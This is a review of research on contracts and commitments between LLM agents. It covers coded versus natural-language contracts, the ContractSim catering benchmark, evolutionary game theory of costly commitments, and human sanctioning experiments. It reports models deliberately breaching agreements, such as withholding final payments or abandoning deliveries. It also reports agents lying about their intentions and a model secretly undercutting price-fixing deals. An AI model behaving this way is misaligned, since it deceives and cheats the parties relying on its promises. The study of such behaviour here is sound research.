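On boards where each player needed the other, both finished in 61% of games without a contract. A coded trading contract raised this to 79%, but a natural language contract lowered it to 46%.

The two kinds of trading contract were about equally good, each covering about 2.6 tiles per game. The players needed four between them, so they still had to make further promises during play. They agreed to 1.4 further arrangements per game under coded contracts, but only 0.7 under natural language contracts. Models that declined such an arrangement cited the existing contract as a reason 94% of the time under natural language contracts and 74% of the time under coded ones. They seem to have believed the contract already covered what they needed.

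The judge wrongly approved only 3 of 1,155 moves, so its mistakes don't explain the gap. A more likely cause is that the players never received a clear list of what they had agreed. Unlike the natural language contract, the coded one was carried out by code and came with a summary that both players checked and that stayed available throughout the game. A natural language contract with a written summary might do much better, but Wyse and colleagues didn't test one.

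### Bargaining on unequal boards

On boards where only the blue player needed help, coded trading contracts raised its average reward by 68% but did not significantly change the red player's. Both players did better than they could have done alone on only 6% of these boards. This is surprising because the models were told to cooperate only when they strictly benefit.

The form of the contract makes it hard for the red player to profit. It loses 5 points for each chip it gives away, and the blue player can compensate it only by covering blue tiles. If the red player's route avoids those tiles, it would need to find a new route that uses them. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models often miss such opportunities and settle for a balanced deal instead. In 49% of cases on these boards, both players agreed to cover the same number of tiles.

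Points contracts make it easy for the stronger player to use its advantage. On 39% of the unequal boards, only one player was due to receive any points, and for the Qwen models this rose to 74%. As the stronger player, GPT-4.1 negotiated a net 12.9 points when the two sides could see each other's positions and chips, and 5.1 when they couldn't. Even on boards where the players were in equal positions, the one that opened the negotiation secured about 60% of the points.

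However, one-sided terms don't necessarily lead to a one-sided division of the gains. In one game, the blue player needed a single red chip and agreed to pay 18 points for finishing, while the red player owed nothing in return. If both players take a shortest route, the deal raises the red player's score from 70 to 83 and the blue player's from 0 to 57. The blue player keeps most of the gain because the rules cap the payment at 20 points. Without that cap, a selfish red player could demand nearly everything, as the proposer of a transfer contract can in theory.

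### Small games and older models

Both studies use small games with two or three players, complete information about the payoffs, and code that carries out the terms. Most of the CT-Bench results rest on one game per board for each model. The models were several releases old by December 2026. Newer ones would probably write better contracts and delegate more reliably, since the weakest models caused most of the failures in CoopEval. They might also bargain harder, so average payoffs are more likely to improve than the division of the gains.

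Ng and Shen published a larger market simulation in July 2026, but it also used an older model, DeepSeek-V3. A trader could take a partner's goods without delivering its own, but under a signed contract it then had to pay the partner 6, twice the value of one unit. Mediation did better than these contracts, the reverse of their order in CoopEval, which supports Tewolde's warning about reading too much into the ranking.

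*Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (October 2026) studies a one-shot game in which one agent must invest before it knows whether the other will demand better terms. The agents made the investments that equilibrium theory predicts for the game as the researchers described it to them. This result is encouraging for simple contracts with clearly stated payoffs, but enforcement still matters. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that language models break contracts when doing so benefits them.

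## Language models whose contracts nobody enforces

In CoopEval and CT-Bench, code carried out whatever contracts the models signed. Most commercial contracts, by contrast, leave each side to decide repeatedly whether to do what it promised. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, by Sajja, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, presents ContractSim, a test suite that puts language models in this position, with no court, judge or fines.

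### A catering contract

Two models play a customer and a caterer, and have up to 50 rounds to negotiate a contract in ordinary language. The contract must state a price for each dish (pizza, pasta and soup), how many of each the caterer will deliver, and how much the customer will pay each time. The models can add any other terms.

The contract then runs for eleven weeks. The customer makes six payments, in the odd weeks, and the caterer makes five deliveries, in the even weeks. The customer decides each time how much to pay, and the caterer decides how much to buy and cook. They can't talk, renegotiate or get a refund, so if one cheats, the other can only stop paying or delivering.

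The game has six versions, which combine no, low or high uncertainty with customers who value the food less or more. Under high uncertainty, ingredient prices vary between deliveries and leftover ingredients spoil. As little as half of an order may arrive, but the caterer pays for all of it.

### A contract as a constraint on behaviour

Sajja and colleagues treat a contract $\omega$ as a test that a finished game passes or fails. Write $\tau$ for everything that happened over the eleven weeks, and let $C^{\omega}(\tau)$ be 1 if both sides did what the contract required and 0 otherwise. The players' joint policy $\pi$ complies with the contract if

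$$\Pr\left[C^{\omega}(\tau) = 1 \mid \pi\right] \ge 1 - \epsilon.$$

The researchers set $\epsilon$ to 0.05, so a policy can still comply if bad luck ruins a delivery in up to 5% of games.

To apply the test, a separate language model translates the text into prices, quantities and payments. It also looks for contingency clauses, which specify what happens if something goes wrong. These might let the caterer substitute one dish for another or make up a shortfall next time, or let the customer deduct the price of missing food from the next payment. The researchers checked all the final agreements by hand and found no translation errors.

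They then define three benchmark players. The complier earns as much as it can while keeping to the contract, assuming the other side also keeps to it. The exploiter ignores the contract and earns as much as it can against a complier. The conditional complier behaves like the complier until the other side breaches, then switches to the best response to an exploiter.

In this game, if the customer pays regardless, the caterer earns most by taking the money and delivering nothing, so the exploiting caterer never delivers. The exploiting customer never pays. The best response to a partner that does nothing is to do nothing, so the conditional complier stops completely after a breach.

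### What the models agreed to

The researchers paired Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol in every combination, and the models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. The researchers valued each contract by calculating what each side could expect if both were conditional compliers. By this measure, 84.9% of the contracts benefited both sides, and the rest were worse for at least one model than walking away.

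These failures occurred mainly in the most uncertain games. With no or low uncertainty, all nine pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. With high uncertainty, seven of the nine did so when the customer valued the food highly, and only three when it did not.

The thin margin in that last case probably explains much of the difference. One pizza, one pasta and one soup are together worth $21 to a customer with low valuations. The ingredients cost $12 on average, but about a quarter of each order goes missing, so the caterer must spend around $16 to receive them, before any spoilage. The other kind of customer values the same food at $35, which leaves far more room for a pricing mistake.

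A simple bargaining program, however, found mutually beneficial contracts even under high uncertainty. It started with an ambitious target, gradually lowered it, and made counteroffers by randomly changing the other side's last proposal. Like the models, it had access only to its own side's private information. In 14% to 32% of the models' agreements, depending on the model, the caterer had passed up an earlier offer from the customer that was better for it than the final contract.

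Without prompting, the models also failed to add contingency clauses, under which a lost shipment could have counted as a delay instead of a breach. When the researchers suggested such clauses, the models included more of them, but the contracts were little more likely to succeed.

### Who kept the contracts

To study how models carry out contracts separately from how they negotiate them, the researchers generated 180 contracts with an optimizer. Each model played both roles against each benchmark player. Including games between two benchmark players, there were 4,860 games. The table shows the results against conditional compliers, which never cheat a partner that is keeping its side of the contract. A customer's earnings are its remaining money plus the value of the food it received.

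| Player | Customer: breached first | Customer: earned | Caterer: breached first | Caterer: earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | $347 | 41.7% | $54 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | $356 | 16.1% | $41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | $366 | 28.9% | $55 |
| Conditional complier | 0% | $344 | 2.8% | $49 |
| Exploiter | 100% | $200 | 100% | $56 |

GPT-5.6 Sol typically paid until it had received all the food, then withheld the last payment. While the caterer was complying, the model met its obligations 83% of the time, the rate for a customer that misses one payment in six. Withholding the last payment earned it $22 more than full compliance. The exploiter, which never paid, did much worse because the caterer stopped delivering.

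Among caterers, the exploiter did best, by taking the first payment and delivering nothing. This result was due as much to the contracts as to the players. One contract, reproduced in full in the paper, pays the caterer $130 of its $180 in the first two instalments. After the second, the caterer has only $50 left to collect but still owes four deliveries, whose ingredients would cost about $96 even if none went missing. A caterer interested only in profit should stop delivering at that point. In one game, Claude Opus 5 did this, reasoning that the remaining payments no longer covered its costs.

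The optimizer searched for contracts with a high expected combined benefit to the two sides, assuming that both would comply. Its objective therefore did not favor timing the payments to discourage breach. Better-timed payments might have led to fewer breaches, and the experiment does not show whether models would keep contracts they negotiate themselves.

The models were fairly good at protecting themselves. When the other side breached first, they stopped complying in at least 89.5% of games, but some were slow to react. When a customer never paid, Claude Opus 5 lost about $20 on ingredients before it gave up, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing.

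### Unable or unwilling

The researchers rule out difficult terms as the reason caterers breach contracts. They compared contracts whose estimated chance of being fulfilled ranged from 55% to 95%, with and without contingency clauses, and the models breached about as often in every case.

This is clearly right for customers, since paying a stated amount is easy, but the comparison is less convincing for caterers. The main games used a single random seed, and the conditional complier breached only 2.8% of its contracts as a caterer, far fewer than the estimated chances would suggest. The contracts rated as hard were therefore probably not much harder in the games played. But the low breach rate also shows that a competent caterer could have fulfilled nearly all of them.

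The models' written reasoning gives more direct evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 read the reasoning and the record of play behind each model's first breach and sorted the breaches into three types.

| | Deliberate | Planning failure | Misread the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers, average of three models | 93.6% | 0% | 6.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 as caterer | 89.3% | 9.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as caterer | 50.0% | 31.8% | 18.2% |
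| Gemini 3.6 Flash as caterer | 27.6% | 65.5% | 6.9% |

Difficulty seems to explain most of Gemini's breaches as a caterer. It breached deliberately in only 8 of 180 games, compared with 67 for Claude. This classification is preliminary because one model made it in a single pass, and 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 162 breaches as a customer came with no usable reasoning.

### Why the last payment is the weak point

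Suppose a customer has agreed to pay a supplier 7 after each of three deliveries. Each delivery costs the supplier 4 and is worth 12 to the customer. The supplier stops delivering if the customer misses a payment.

| Payments the customer makes | Customer gains | Supplier gains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | −4 |
| First only | 17 | −1 |
| First and second | 22 | 2 |
| All three | 15 | 9 |

A customer that never pays gets one delivery and gains 12, less than it would by paying in full, so the threat to stop delivering deters this. But after the third delivery the supplier has nothing left to withhold, so the customer can keep the last 7 without consequences.

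If the supplier is also selfish and foresees this, it won't deliver anything. It won't make the third delivery, because that costs 4 and brings in nothing. The customer then has no reason to make the second payment, since no further delivery will follow. Knowing this, the supplier won't make the second delivery, and by the same argument it won't make the first. This reasoning from the last step to the first is called backward induction.

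Real players seldom follow backward induction to its conclusion. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) tested early chatbots in a trust game, in which one player sends points to another, who may return none. Backward induction predicts that nobody will send anything, but Claude sent about half its points in a single game and over 60% at the start of a repeated one. In ContractSim, GPT-5.6 Sol mostly applied the argument only to the final payment, which it recognized it could safely withhold. Its partner kept delivering until then. The best deviators in Diplomacy also waited until retaliation was weak.

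Paying for the last delivery in advance gives the supplier a reason to cheat instead, because it can take the 7 and save the 4 by not delivering. A smaller final payment reduces the temptation but doesn't remove it, because one side always moves last.

The remedy is to make sure that the last payment isn't the end of the relationship. If the two sides expect to go on signing contracts indefinitely, the threat of ending all future cooperation can deter breach, as it does in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Let $R$ be what a player earns from a contract by complying, $T$ what it earns from its best breach, and $P$ what it earns once cooperation has ended. Sajja and colleagues show that compliance is then an equilibrium if each later contract counts at least

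$$\delta^* = \frac{T - R}{T - P}$$

times as much as the one before it. For the customer in the example, this is $(22 - 15)/(22 - 0)$, or about 0.32.

Suppliers could also refuse to deal with customers they expect to cheat. This works against gross exploitation, but the supplier in the example still gains 2 when the customer skips the last payment, so it would do better to sign than to refuse, even if it knew in advance that the customer would cheat.

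### What a sentence in the prompt changed

The researchers repeated the games with extra instructions. In one version, they told the model to avoid breaching first and to plan ahead so that it would not be forced to. In another, they told it that the game was repeated and that it might lose future contracts with the same partner if it breached. These instructions reduced breach rates, which had ranged from 16% to 90%, to between 2.8% and 13.1%. Most of the other additions, which included advice to plan for several possible outcomes, made no significant difference.

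Compliance cost the models money. When the prompt combined the ban with the warning about future contracts, customers' earnings fell towards those of the conditional complier, as one would expect if they had simply stopped withholding payments. Gemini stayed above that level because it continued to breach. Caterers earned well below the conditional complier, so they lost more than what they had gained by cheating. They may have bought more ingredients than they needed, to be safe, whereas the conditional complier calculates its orders.

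The large effect of one sentence is encouraging, but the model's owner decides whether to include it. The other party can't see the prompt, and an owner who leaves the sentence out earns more.

### Models told to maximize profit

The standard prompt included the line "Your priority is maximizing your profit" for caterers and an equivalent goal for customers. It mentioned no legal penalty or damage to reputation. Withholding the last payment is the right answer under those instructions, and a model that paid arguably failed at its task. The breach rates are therefore a poor estimate of how often these models would cheat if their owners hadn't set profit as the goal.

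The instruction can't be the whole explanation, because all three models received it and their rates of breaching first as customers still ranged from 27% to 90% of games. The story around the game also mattered. The researchers recast one of the highly uncertain catering games as hotel cleaning and as AI hosting, multiplying all the sums of money by 100 and 1,000 but changing nothing else of substance, so a model that only calculated profit would have behaved the same way in all three. Averaged over both roles and all three kinds of partner, Claude Opus 5 breached first in 32% of the catering games, 44% of the cleaning games and 57% of the hosting games. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 58% to 70%, while Gemini's barely changed.

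Shi and colleagues also told their models to maximize their own payout, in one-shot games where the researchers assigned each model a public promise. On average, models broke the promise 73% of the time when they could gain from it without hurting the group, and 38% of the time when the gain came at the group's expense. The models seem to consider more than their own payoff even when told to maximize it, but not enough for a partner to rely on them.

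A better test would give the models an ordinary business role and leave profit out of the instructions. *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* included experiments without the instruction to maximize, but its agents still acted as sales or procurement agents for a company.

### Other tests of unenforced agreements

People seem to be more reliable than the models in ContractSim, at least in a different game. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a chatbot and could exchange messages with it. They almost always kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats to punish. The game had no fixed last round, so they didn't face the last-payment problem.

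Repetition can also make agents more honest without making them more cooperative. In *When Agents Lie*, groups of five agents split a restaurant bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive dish. In groups that mixed Claude Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.2, both models at first announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one about 90% of the time. By the fourth round they had stopped lying, but only because they now announced the expensive dish. A low rate of broken promises is therefore weak evidence of cooperation unless the agents are promising to cooperate.

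Agents may also break a promise because they were never able to keep it, and an owner can't fix this by forbidding them to break promises. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines whether models know what their deployment allows them to do, such as remembering something in a later session.

In the most lifelike test, a simulation by the AI safety company Andon Labs, three models ran competing vending machine businesses. Vending Times (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, and broke 11 agreements, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. According to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026), Claude signed price-fixing agreements while secretly cutting its own prices.

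These counts are hard to interpret without knowing how many agreements each model made. Claude broke more agreements than GPT-5.6 Sol here, but GPT-5.6 Sol breached far more often than Claude as a ContractSim customer, so neither test shows which model is more trustworthy in general. Breaking a price-fixing agreement is also good for shoppers, who would have paid more if the models had kept it.

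## Evolutionary models in which arranging a commitment costs something

Agreements cost nothing to arrange in most of the experiments described so far. In practice, somebody has to draft the terms, get the other side to sign and perhaps pay a lawyer, and each side would rather leave this to the other. The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos, Tom Lenaerts and their colleagues have built a series of mathematical models of this problem. An early paper, *The emergence of commitments and cooperation* (2012), showed that cooperation can emerge if the penalty for breach is large enough compared with the cost of managing the deal. *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) then worked out how large the penalty has to be and which strategies undermine the arrangement.

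### A population that copies success

These models belong to evolutionary game theory. Each agent follows a fixed strategy without needing to understand the game, and strategies that earn more become more common, as in CoopEval's selection experiment.

Han and colleagues' population has 100 agents, who meet in pairs and play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. From time to time, an agent with payoff $f_A$ compares itself with a random other agent, with payoff $f_B$, and copies that agent's strategy with probability

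$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta(f_B - f_A)\right)}.$$

The researchers set $\beta$, the strength of selection, to 0.1, so an agent copies somebody who earns 1 more with probability 52.5% and somebody who earns 1 less with probability 47.5%. Each step favours the better strategy only slightly, but the advantage accumulates. Very rarely, an agent switches to a random strategy, which either spreads to everyone or dies out before the next random switch.

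### Who pays for the agreement

A proposer offers a deal in which both agents cooperate, and pays a cost $e$ to arrange it. If the other agent accepts and then defects, it pays the proposer compensation $d$. If the other agent refuses, the two don't play, nobody pays anything, and each gets the same as from mutual defection. The population can contain five strategies:

- **Proposers** offer the deal and keep it.
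- **Cooperators** always cooperate and accept any deal, but never propose one.
- **Defectors** always defect and refuse every deal.
- **Fake acceptors** accept the deal and then defect.
- **Free-riders** cooperate under a deal that somebody else has arranged, and otherwise defect.

The table gives the running example's payoffs, which are 1 higher than the paper's. When two proposers meet, either may pay, so each pays $e/2$ on average.

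| Other agent | Proposer gets | Other agent gets | Two of the other kind get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | $2 - e/2$ | $2 - e/2$ | $2 - e/2$ each |
| Cooperator | $2 - e$ | 2 | 2 each |
| Defector | 1 | 1 | 1 each |
| Fake acceptor | $d - e$ | $3 - d$ | 1 each |
| Free-rider | $2 - e$ | 2 | 1 each |

### When proposers have the advantage

Write $\pi(A,B)$ for what strategy $A$ earns against strategy $B$. In a large population, a single $A$ is more likely to take over a population of $B$ than the reverse if

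$$\pi(A,A) + \pi(A,B) > \pi(B,A) + \pi(B,B).$$

This is the same as saying that $A$ earns more when half the population uses each strategy. For proposers against free-riders, the condition is

$$\left(2 - \tfrac{e}{2}\right) + (2 - e) > 2 + 1, \quad\text{so}\quad e < \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

For proposers against fake acceptors, it is

$$\left(2 - \tfrac{e}{2}\right) + (d - e) > (3 - d) + 1, \quad\text{so}\quad d > 1 + 0.75e.$$

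Against defectors, proposers need only $e < 2$. These results agree with Han and colleagues' general conditions, $e < 2(b-c)/3$ and $d > c + 3e/4$, where cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by $c$ and raises the other's by $b$. The running example has $c = 1$ and $b = 2$.

A free-rider never defects against a proposer, and it earns more than the proposer when they meet because it gives up no payoff to arrange the deal. But two free-riders defect against each other, because neither arranges a deal. If arranging a deal takes too much of the proposer's payoff, this weakness no longer outweighs what free-riders save. Compensation just above 1 would be enough to make cheating unprofitable for fake acceptors, but proposers also have to make up for the payoff they lose by arranging deals.

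Plain cooperators always have the advantage over proposers, because they get the same protection without the cost of arranging commitments. But a population of only cooperators has no protection, so one of the defecting strategies soon takes over, and proposers then have to displace it. The population therefore keeps cycling between these strategies, and cooperation never becomes permanent.

### How often cooperation appears

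Han and colleagues present their simulation results as graphs. The approximate figures below come from solving their equations with the same population size and strength of selection. Each figure is the percentage of time the whole population uses a strategy, and the last column is the total for proposers and cooperators.

| Cost $e$ | Compensation $d$ | Proposers | Free-riders | Fake acceptors | All cooperation |
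|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 | 81% | 5% | 2% | 85% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 68% | 11% | 3% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 48% | 24% | 4% | 53% |
| 1 | 4 | 16% | 52% | 5% | 19% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 64% | 11% | 7% | 68% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 26% | 11% | 44% | 28% |

Compensation has a large effect near its threshold, which is about 1.19 when $e$ is 0.25, and very little effect above it, while the cost of arranging the deal matters throughout. Han and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their graphs. Raising the compensation therefore can't make up for an arrangement cost that is too high.

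They also compared proposers with agents that pay a cost to punish defectors without any prior agreement. When $e$ was about 0.05, the punishment had to be about 14 to produce as much cooperation as agreements did. At higher costs, punishment worked better than agreements because it also deterred the free-riders.

If a cheated proposer collects compensation only half the time, the compensation has to be twice as large, as with an uncertain fine. When $e$ is 0.25, that is about 2.4.

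A proposer can also refuse a deal unless the other agent pays half the cost of arranging it. Because free-riders can't get a deal without paying their share, the conditions relax to $e < 2$ and $d > 1 + 0.25e$, and the cost can be three times as high before proposers lose their advantage.

### Free-riders who keep defectors out

These calculations assume that everyone soon ends up with the same strategy. In *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation*, Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2017) allowed for mixed populations and found that proposers and free-riders often coexist. By their formula, proposers make up about 86% of the mixture when $e$ is 0.25. Two free-riders then meet in only about 2% of encounters, so cooperation remains common despite the free-riders.

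Free-riders even help proposers spread if a proposer has to pay $e$ before it knows whether the other agent will accept. In a population of defectors, proposers lose $e$ in every encounter and die out. Free-riders do as well as defectors there, since nobody offers them a deal, and can become more common by chance. A proposer gains 1 from each free-rider it meets but pays $e$ in every encounter, so at $e = 0.25$ proposers start to spread once free-riders are more than a quarter of the population. When the researchers removed free-riders from this version, defectors took over.

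### Larger groups

In a group, one player's refusal can prevent an agreement for everyone. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2014), in *Avoiding or Restricting Defectors in Public Goods Games?*, compared two responses to refusal in a common-pot game. Avoiders cancel the project if anyone refuses, which is also how Christoffersen and colleagues' transfer contracts work. Restrictors go ahead but pay extra to limit how much the refusers get from the pot.

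Suppose each of $N$ agents can contribute 1 and the pot grows by a factor $r$. The proposers share the cost $e$ between them, and avoiders have the advantage over free-riders if

$$e < \frac{r - 1}{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}}.$$

With $r = 3$, the limit is about 0.88 for a group of five and 0.68 for a group of ten. Under the formula, the limit falls as group size increases if $r$ stays the same, although the paper describes it as rising.

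Restriction becomes more attractive as groups grow, because more proposers can share its cost and a large group is more likely to include someone who refuses. If restrictors can exclude refusers completely, then with $r = 3$ and $e = 0.25$, restricting is better than cancelling as long as it costs less than about 3.3 in a group of five, or 5.9 in a group of ten. If refusers can't be restricted at all, cancelling is always better. *Evolution of Commitment and Level of Participation in Public Goods Games*, by Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, also studied an intermediate rule that requires a minimum number of agents to join, and found that it led agents to cooperate.

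### Mistakes and apologies

Agreements often cover long relationships, in which someone will eventually make a mistake. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) models this with a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated for ten rounds on average. The proposer pays $e$ once, at the start. An agent occasionally does the opposite of what it intended, and a single defection triggers the compensation and ends the agreement. If each agent errs in 10% of rounds, both avoid errors in only 81% of rounds, so an agreement lasts less than four rounds on average.

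The most successful agents kept their agreements, but once an agreement broke down, they defected for the rest of the game. This strategy did better than refusing to keep playing, and usually better than tit-for-tat. Even with so much retaliation, agents cooperated more than those in a population that couldn't make agreements.

The researchers then let an agent apologize for a defection by paying the other agent an amount $\gamma$, after which the agreement continued. An honest agent pays this only when it makes a mistake. A cheat can defect and apologize in every round, each time paying $\gamma$ but saving the cost of cooperating, which is 1 in the running example. If $\gamma$ is below 1, defecting and apologizing costs the cheat less than cooperating.

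In a single round without mistakes, honest proposers have the advantage over apologizing cheats that accept their deals if the size of the apology, $\gamma$, is greater than $1 + 0.75e$, where $e$ is the cost of the deal. Over ten rounds, that cost is spread out, so the threshold falls to about $1 + 0.075e$. The simulations fit this well. With $e$ at 0.25 and compensation at 4, honest agents that apologized did best when $\gamma$ was between 1 and 4. When $\gamma$ was below 1, cheats took over and there was less cooperation than without apologies. Very large apologies also failed. With 10% errors, revenge became the better strategy again when $\gamma$ reached about 7.

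When agents could choose how much to pay and how much to demand, apologies settled in roughly the same range. Agents that demanded a larger apology than they offered always did badly. The contingency clauses in ContractSim serve a similar purpose. By the logic of this model, a deduction for missing food should be larger than what the caterer would save by leaving the food out. (*When It’s Good to Feel Bad*, which models guilt, notes that a cheap apology can also work if it is impossible to fake.)

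### Rewarding members or punishing breach

An institution could run the agreements instead of leaving them to proposers. Han (2021), in *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation*, studied one that charges the two agents a joining fee $e$, split equally, if both agree to join, which removes free-riding on the arrangement cost. The institution has a budget $u$ for each agent, and can either give $u$ to members who cooperate or take $u$ from members who defect. Under either policy, honest members have the advantage over fake ones only if $u > 1$.

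Punishment doesn't affect agents that never join, because they have promised nothing, whereas a reward makes joining more attractive. Honest members have the advantage over agents that defect without joining if $e < 2$ under punishment, and if $e < 2(1 + u)$ under reward.

The institution can also use part of its budget to pay agents just for being willing to join. Applying the same comparison to Han's payoffs with $u = 2$ gives these limits on the fee.

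| Policy | Nothing spent on joining | Nearly half spent on joining |
|---|---|---|
| Punish breach | 2 | Nearly 6 |
| Reward compliance | 6 | Nearly 8 |

Payments for joining therefore help most when the institution relies on punishment, as Han also found in simulations. In this example, the institution needs more than 1 per agent to deter breach, so it can't spend more than half its budget on payments for joining. If it overspends on them, fake members multiply. Without these payments, reward produced more cooperation than punishment except when the budget and the fee were both low, at around 0.5 or less.

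Comparing the policies at the same $u$ makes reward look better than it is, however. Once everyone complies, punishment costs the institution nothing, but a reward policy still has to pay every agent more than 1 in every game. Mutual cooperation raises each agent's payoff by only 1 over mutual defection. Han acknowledges that rewards may become more expensive as compliance spreads. The highest fees in the table are also bad for the members. At a fee of 4, each member pays 2 to gain 1 from cooperating, so joining is worthwhile only because of the institution's money.

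Mistakes in joining help slightly. As long as everyone joins, agents that cooperate only under an agreement earn the same as agents that always cooperate, so unconditional cooperators can spread by chance and leave the population open to exploitation. If agents sometimes fail to join by accident, unconditional cooperators earn less than agents that require an agreement, and the latter become more common.

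Sanctioning only those who have made a promise can also avoid punishing harmless behaviour. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) applies this idea to a race between AI developers, who can follow safety precautions or ignore them. Penalizing everyone who takes risks can hold back beneficial innovation. In the model, developers could choose whether to make a binding safety pledge, and only those who broke it were sanctioned. This led to good outcomes in every short-term race in the paper.

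### Leaving after signing

In the 2013 model, proposers can protect themselves by not playing with anyone who refuses the deal. Song and Han (2025), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, let agents leave after signing, for a payoff between those of mutual defection and mutual cooperation. This made agents more willing to sign, but they then tended to leave, and cooperation fell almost to zero when signing had even a small cost.

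Song and Han tested two rules for rewarding signers. The strict rule rewarded only signers who cooperated, while the flexible rule rewarded all signers who didn't defect, including those who left. The strict rule produced more cooperation, and a reward of about 0.75 was enough when the payoff for leaving was low. Under the flexible rule, some agents signed, left and collected the reward. But the flexible rule could produce higher welfare when the payoff for leaving was high and the reward was no more than 0.5, because the strict rule then discouraged agents from leaving. Under either rule, a high cost of signing could leave the population with a net loss even when most agents cooperated.

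Other recent models change who enforces the agreement or remove enforcement. In *Words are not Wind* (2023), commitments are public and affect an agent's reputation. Cooperation came close to 90% when agents never misperceived each other's behaviour, but it could fall when the cost of arranging a commitment was very low relative to the benefit of cooperating, because more defecting strategies then survived. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) lets an institution reward or punish the agents who sanction others. In the line of work behind *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (2025), a free, unenforced signal can sustain cooperation even in one-shot games if agents interact locally.

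## Human groups that choose their own enforcement

Economists have also studied who sets up enforcement, using laboratory experiments in which people play for real money. In some of these experiments, the participants decide whether there will be any sanctions.

### Enforcement as a public good

Most of these experiments use the common-pot game. Each of $n$ people receives an amount $w$ and decides how much of it, $g_i$, to contribute. Person $i$ then earns

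$$w - g_i + a\sum_j g_j,$$

where $a$ is what each person gets back for every unit that anyone contributes. As in the versions that learning agents played, selfish players contribute nothing, even though the group does best if everyone contributes everything. Real people usually fall somewhere in between. According to Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2011), in *Self-Organization for Collective Action*, they typically contribute about half their money in the first round, but only about a quarter on average over ten rounds.

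Sanctions can stop this decline, but each person would rather leave the punishing to someone else, as in Diplomacy. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem.

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) challenged the common assumption in political theory that people can't make credible commitments without an outside enforcer. Fishers, irrigators and herders who share a resource have repeatedly organized themselves, monitored each other and punished those who broke their commitments. Markussen and colleagues interpret laboratory evidence from Ostrom's group and others as showing that people use sanctions far more efficiently when they can talk to each other. *Institutions and Cooperation*, a meta-analysis by Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, found that sanctions and communication increased cooperation more than any other experimental feature it examined.

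### Moving to a group with sanctions

In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 2006), 84 participants played 30 rounds in seven groups of 12. At the start of each round, each participant chose one of two communities, only one of which allowed sanctions. Each community had its own pot, which grew by a factor of 1.6 before its members shared it equally. Everyone then received 20 more tokens. Members of the sanctioning community could spend these on rewarding each other, which gave the target one token for each token spent, or on punishing each other, which took three.

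If all 12 people are in the sanctioning community, a member who keeps 20 tokens instead of contributing them gains about 17. A total of six punishment tokens from the other 11 members would take away 18, so fairly little punishment is enough to make free-riding unprofitable.

| | With sanctions | Without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people, first round | 37% | 63% |
| Average earnings, first round | 39.2 | 44.3 |
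| Share of people, last round | 93% | 7% |
| Average contribution, last round | 19.3 | 3.2 |
| Average earnings, last round | 51.4 | 41.9 |

Members could earn at most 52 on average, if everyone contributed everything and nobody spent tokens on sanctions. The sanctioning community almost reached that level by the end, but it did worse than the other community in the early rounds, when its members were still paying to punish each other. Second-order free-riding persisted, since only about 22% of high contributors punished anyone.

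These figures come from one laboratory. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. Before collecting data, they set three conditions for a successful replication. By the last round, most people had to be in the sanctioning community, and its members had to contribute more and earn more than members of the other community. Five cities met all three conditions. In Oxford and Warsaw, members of the sanctioning community contributed far more but did not earn significantly more, and in Oxford only 64% of people ended up there.

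The initial reluctance to join the sanctioning community did not replicate. In each city, between 53% and 69% of people chose it in the first round, compared with 37% in the original experiment. The rules were the same, so the difference is probably due to who took part or to chance.

### Staying outside the organization

In that experiment, anyone who avoided the sanctioning community gave up their share of its pot. Enforcement is harder to set up when outsiders can also benefit from it, as agents who stayed out of a mediator's coalition could. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) studied this case in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, with groups of four who played 20 rounds together, each with three stages.

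1. Each player says whether they are willing to join an organization that makes its members contribute everything.
2. The willing players learn how many of them there are, then vote. The organization forms only if all of them accept, and they share its cost, $c$.
3. Everyone who isn't a member decides freely how much to contribute.

If an organization has $s$ members and outsiders contribute nothing, each member earns $asw - c/s$ and each outsider earns $w + asw$. An outsider therefore earns $w + c/s$ more than a member. The researchers set $w$ to 20 and $c$ to 2, and compared two values of $a$.

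| Members | Member earns, $a = 0.4$ | Outsider earns, $a = 0.4$ | Member earns, $a = 0.65$ | Outsider earns, $a = 0.65$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | – | 20 |
| 1 | 6 | 28 | 11 | 33 |
| 2 | 15 | 36 | 25 | 46 |
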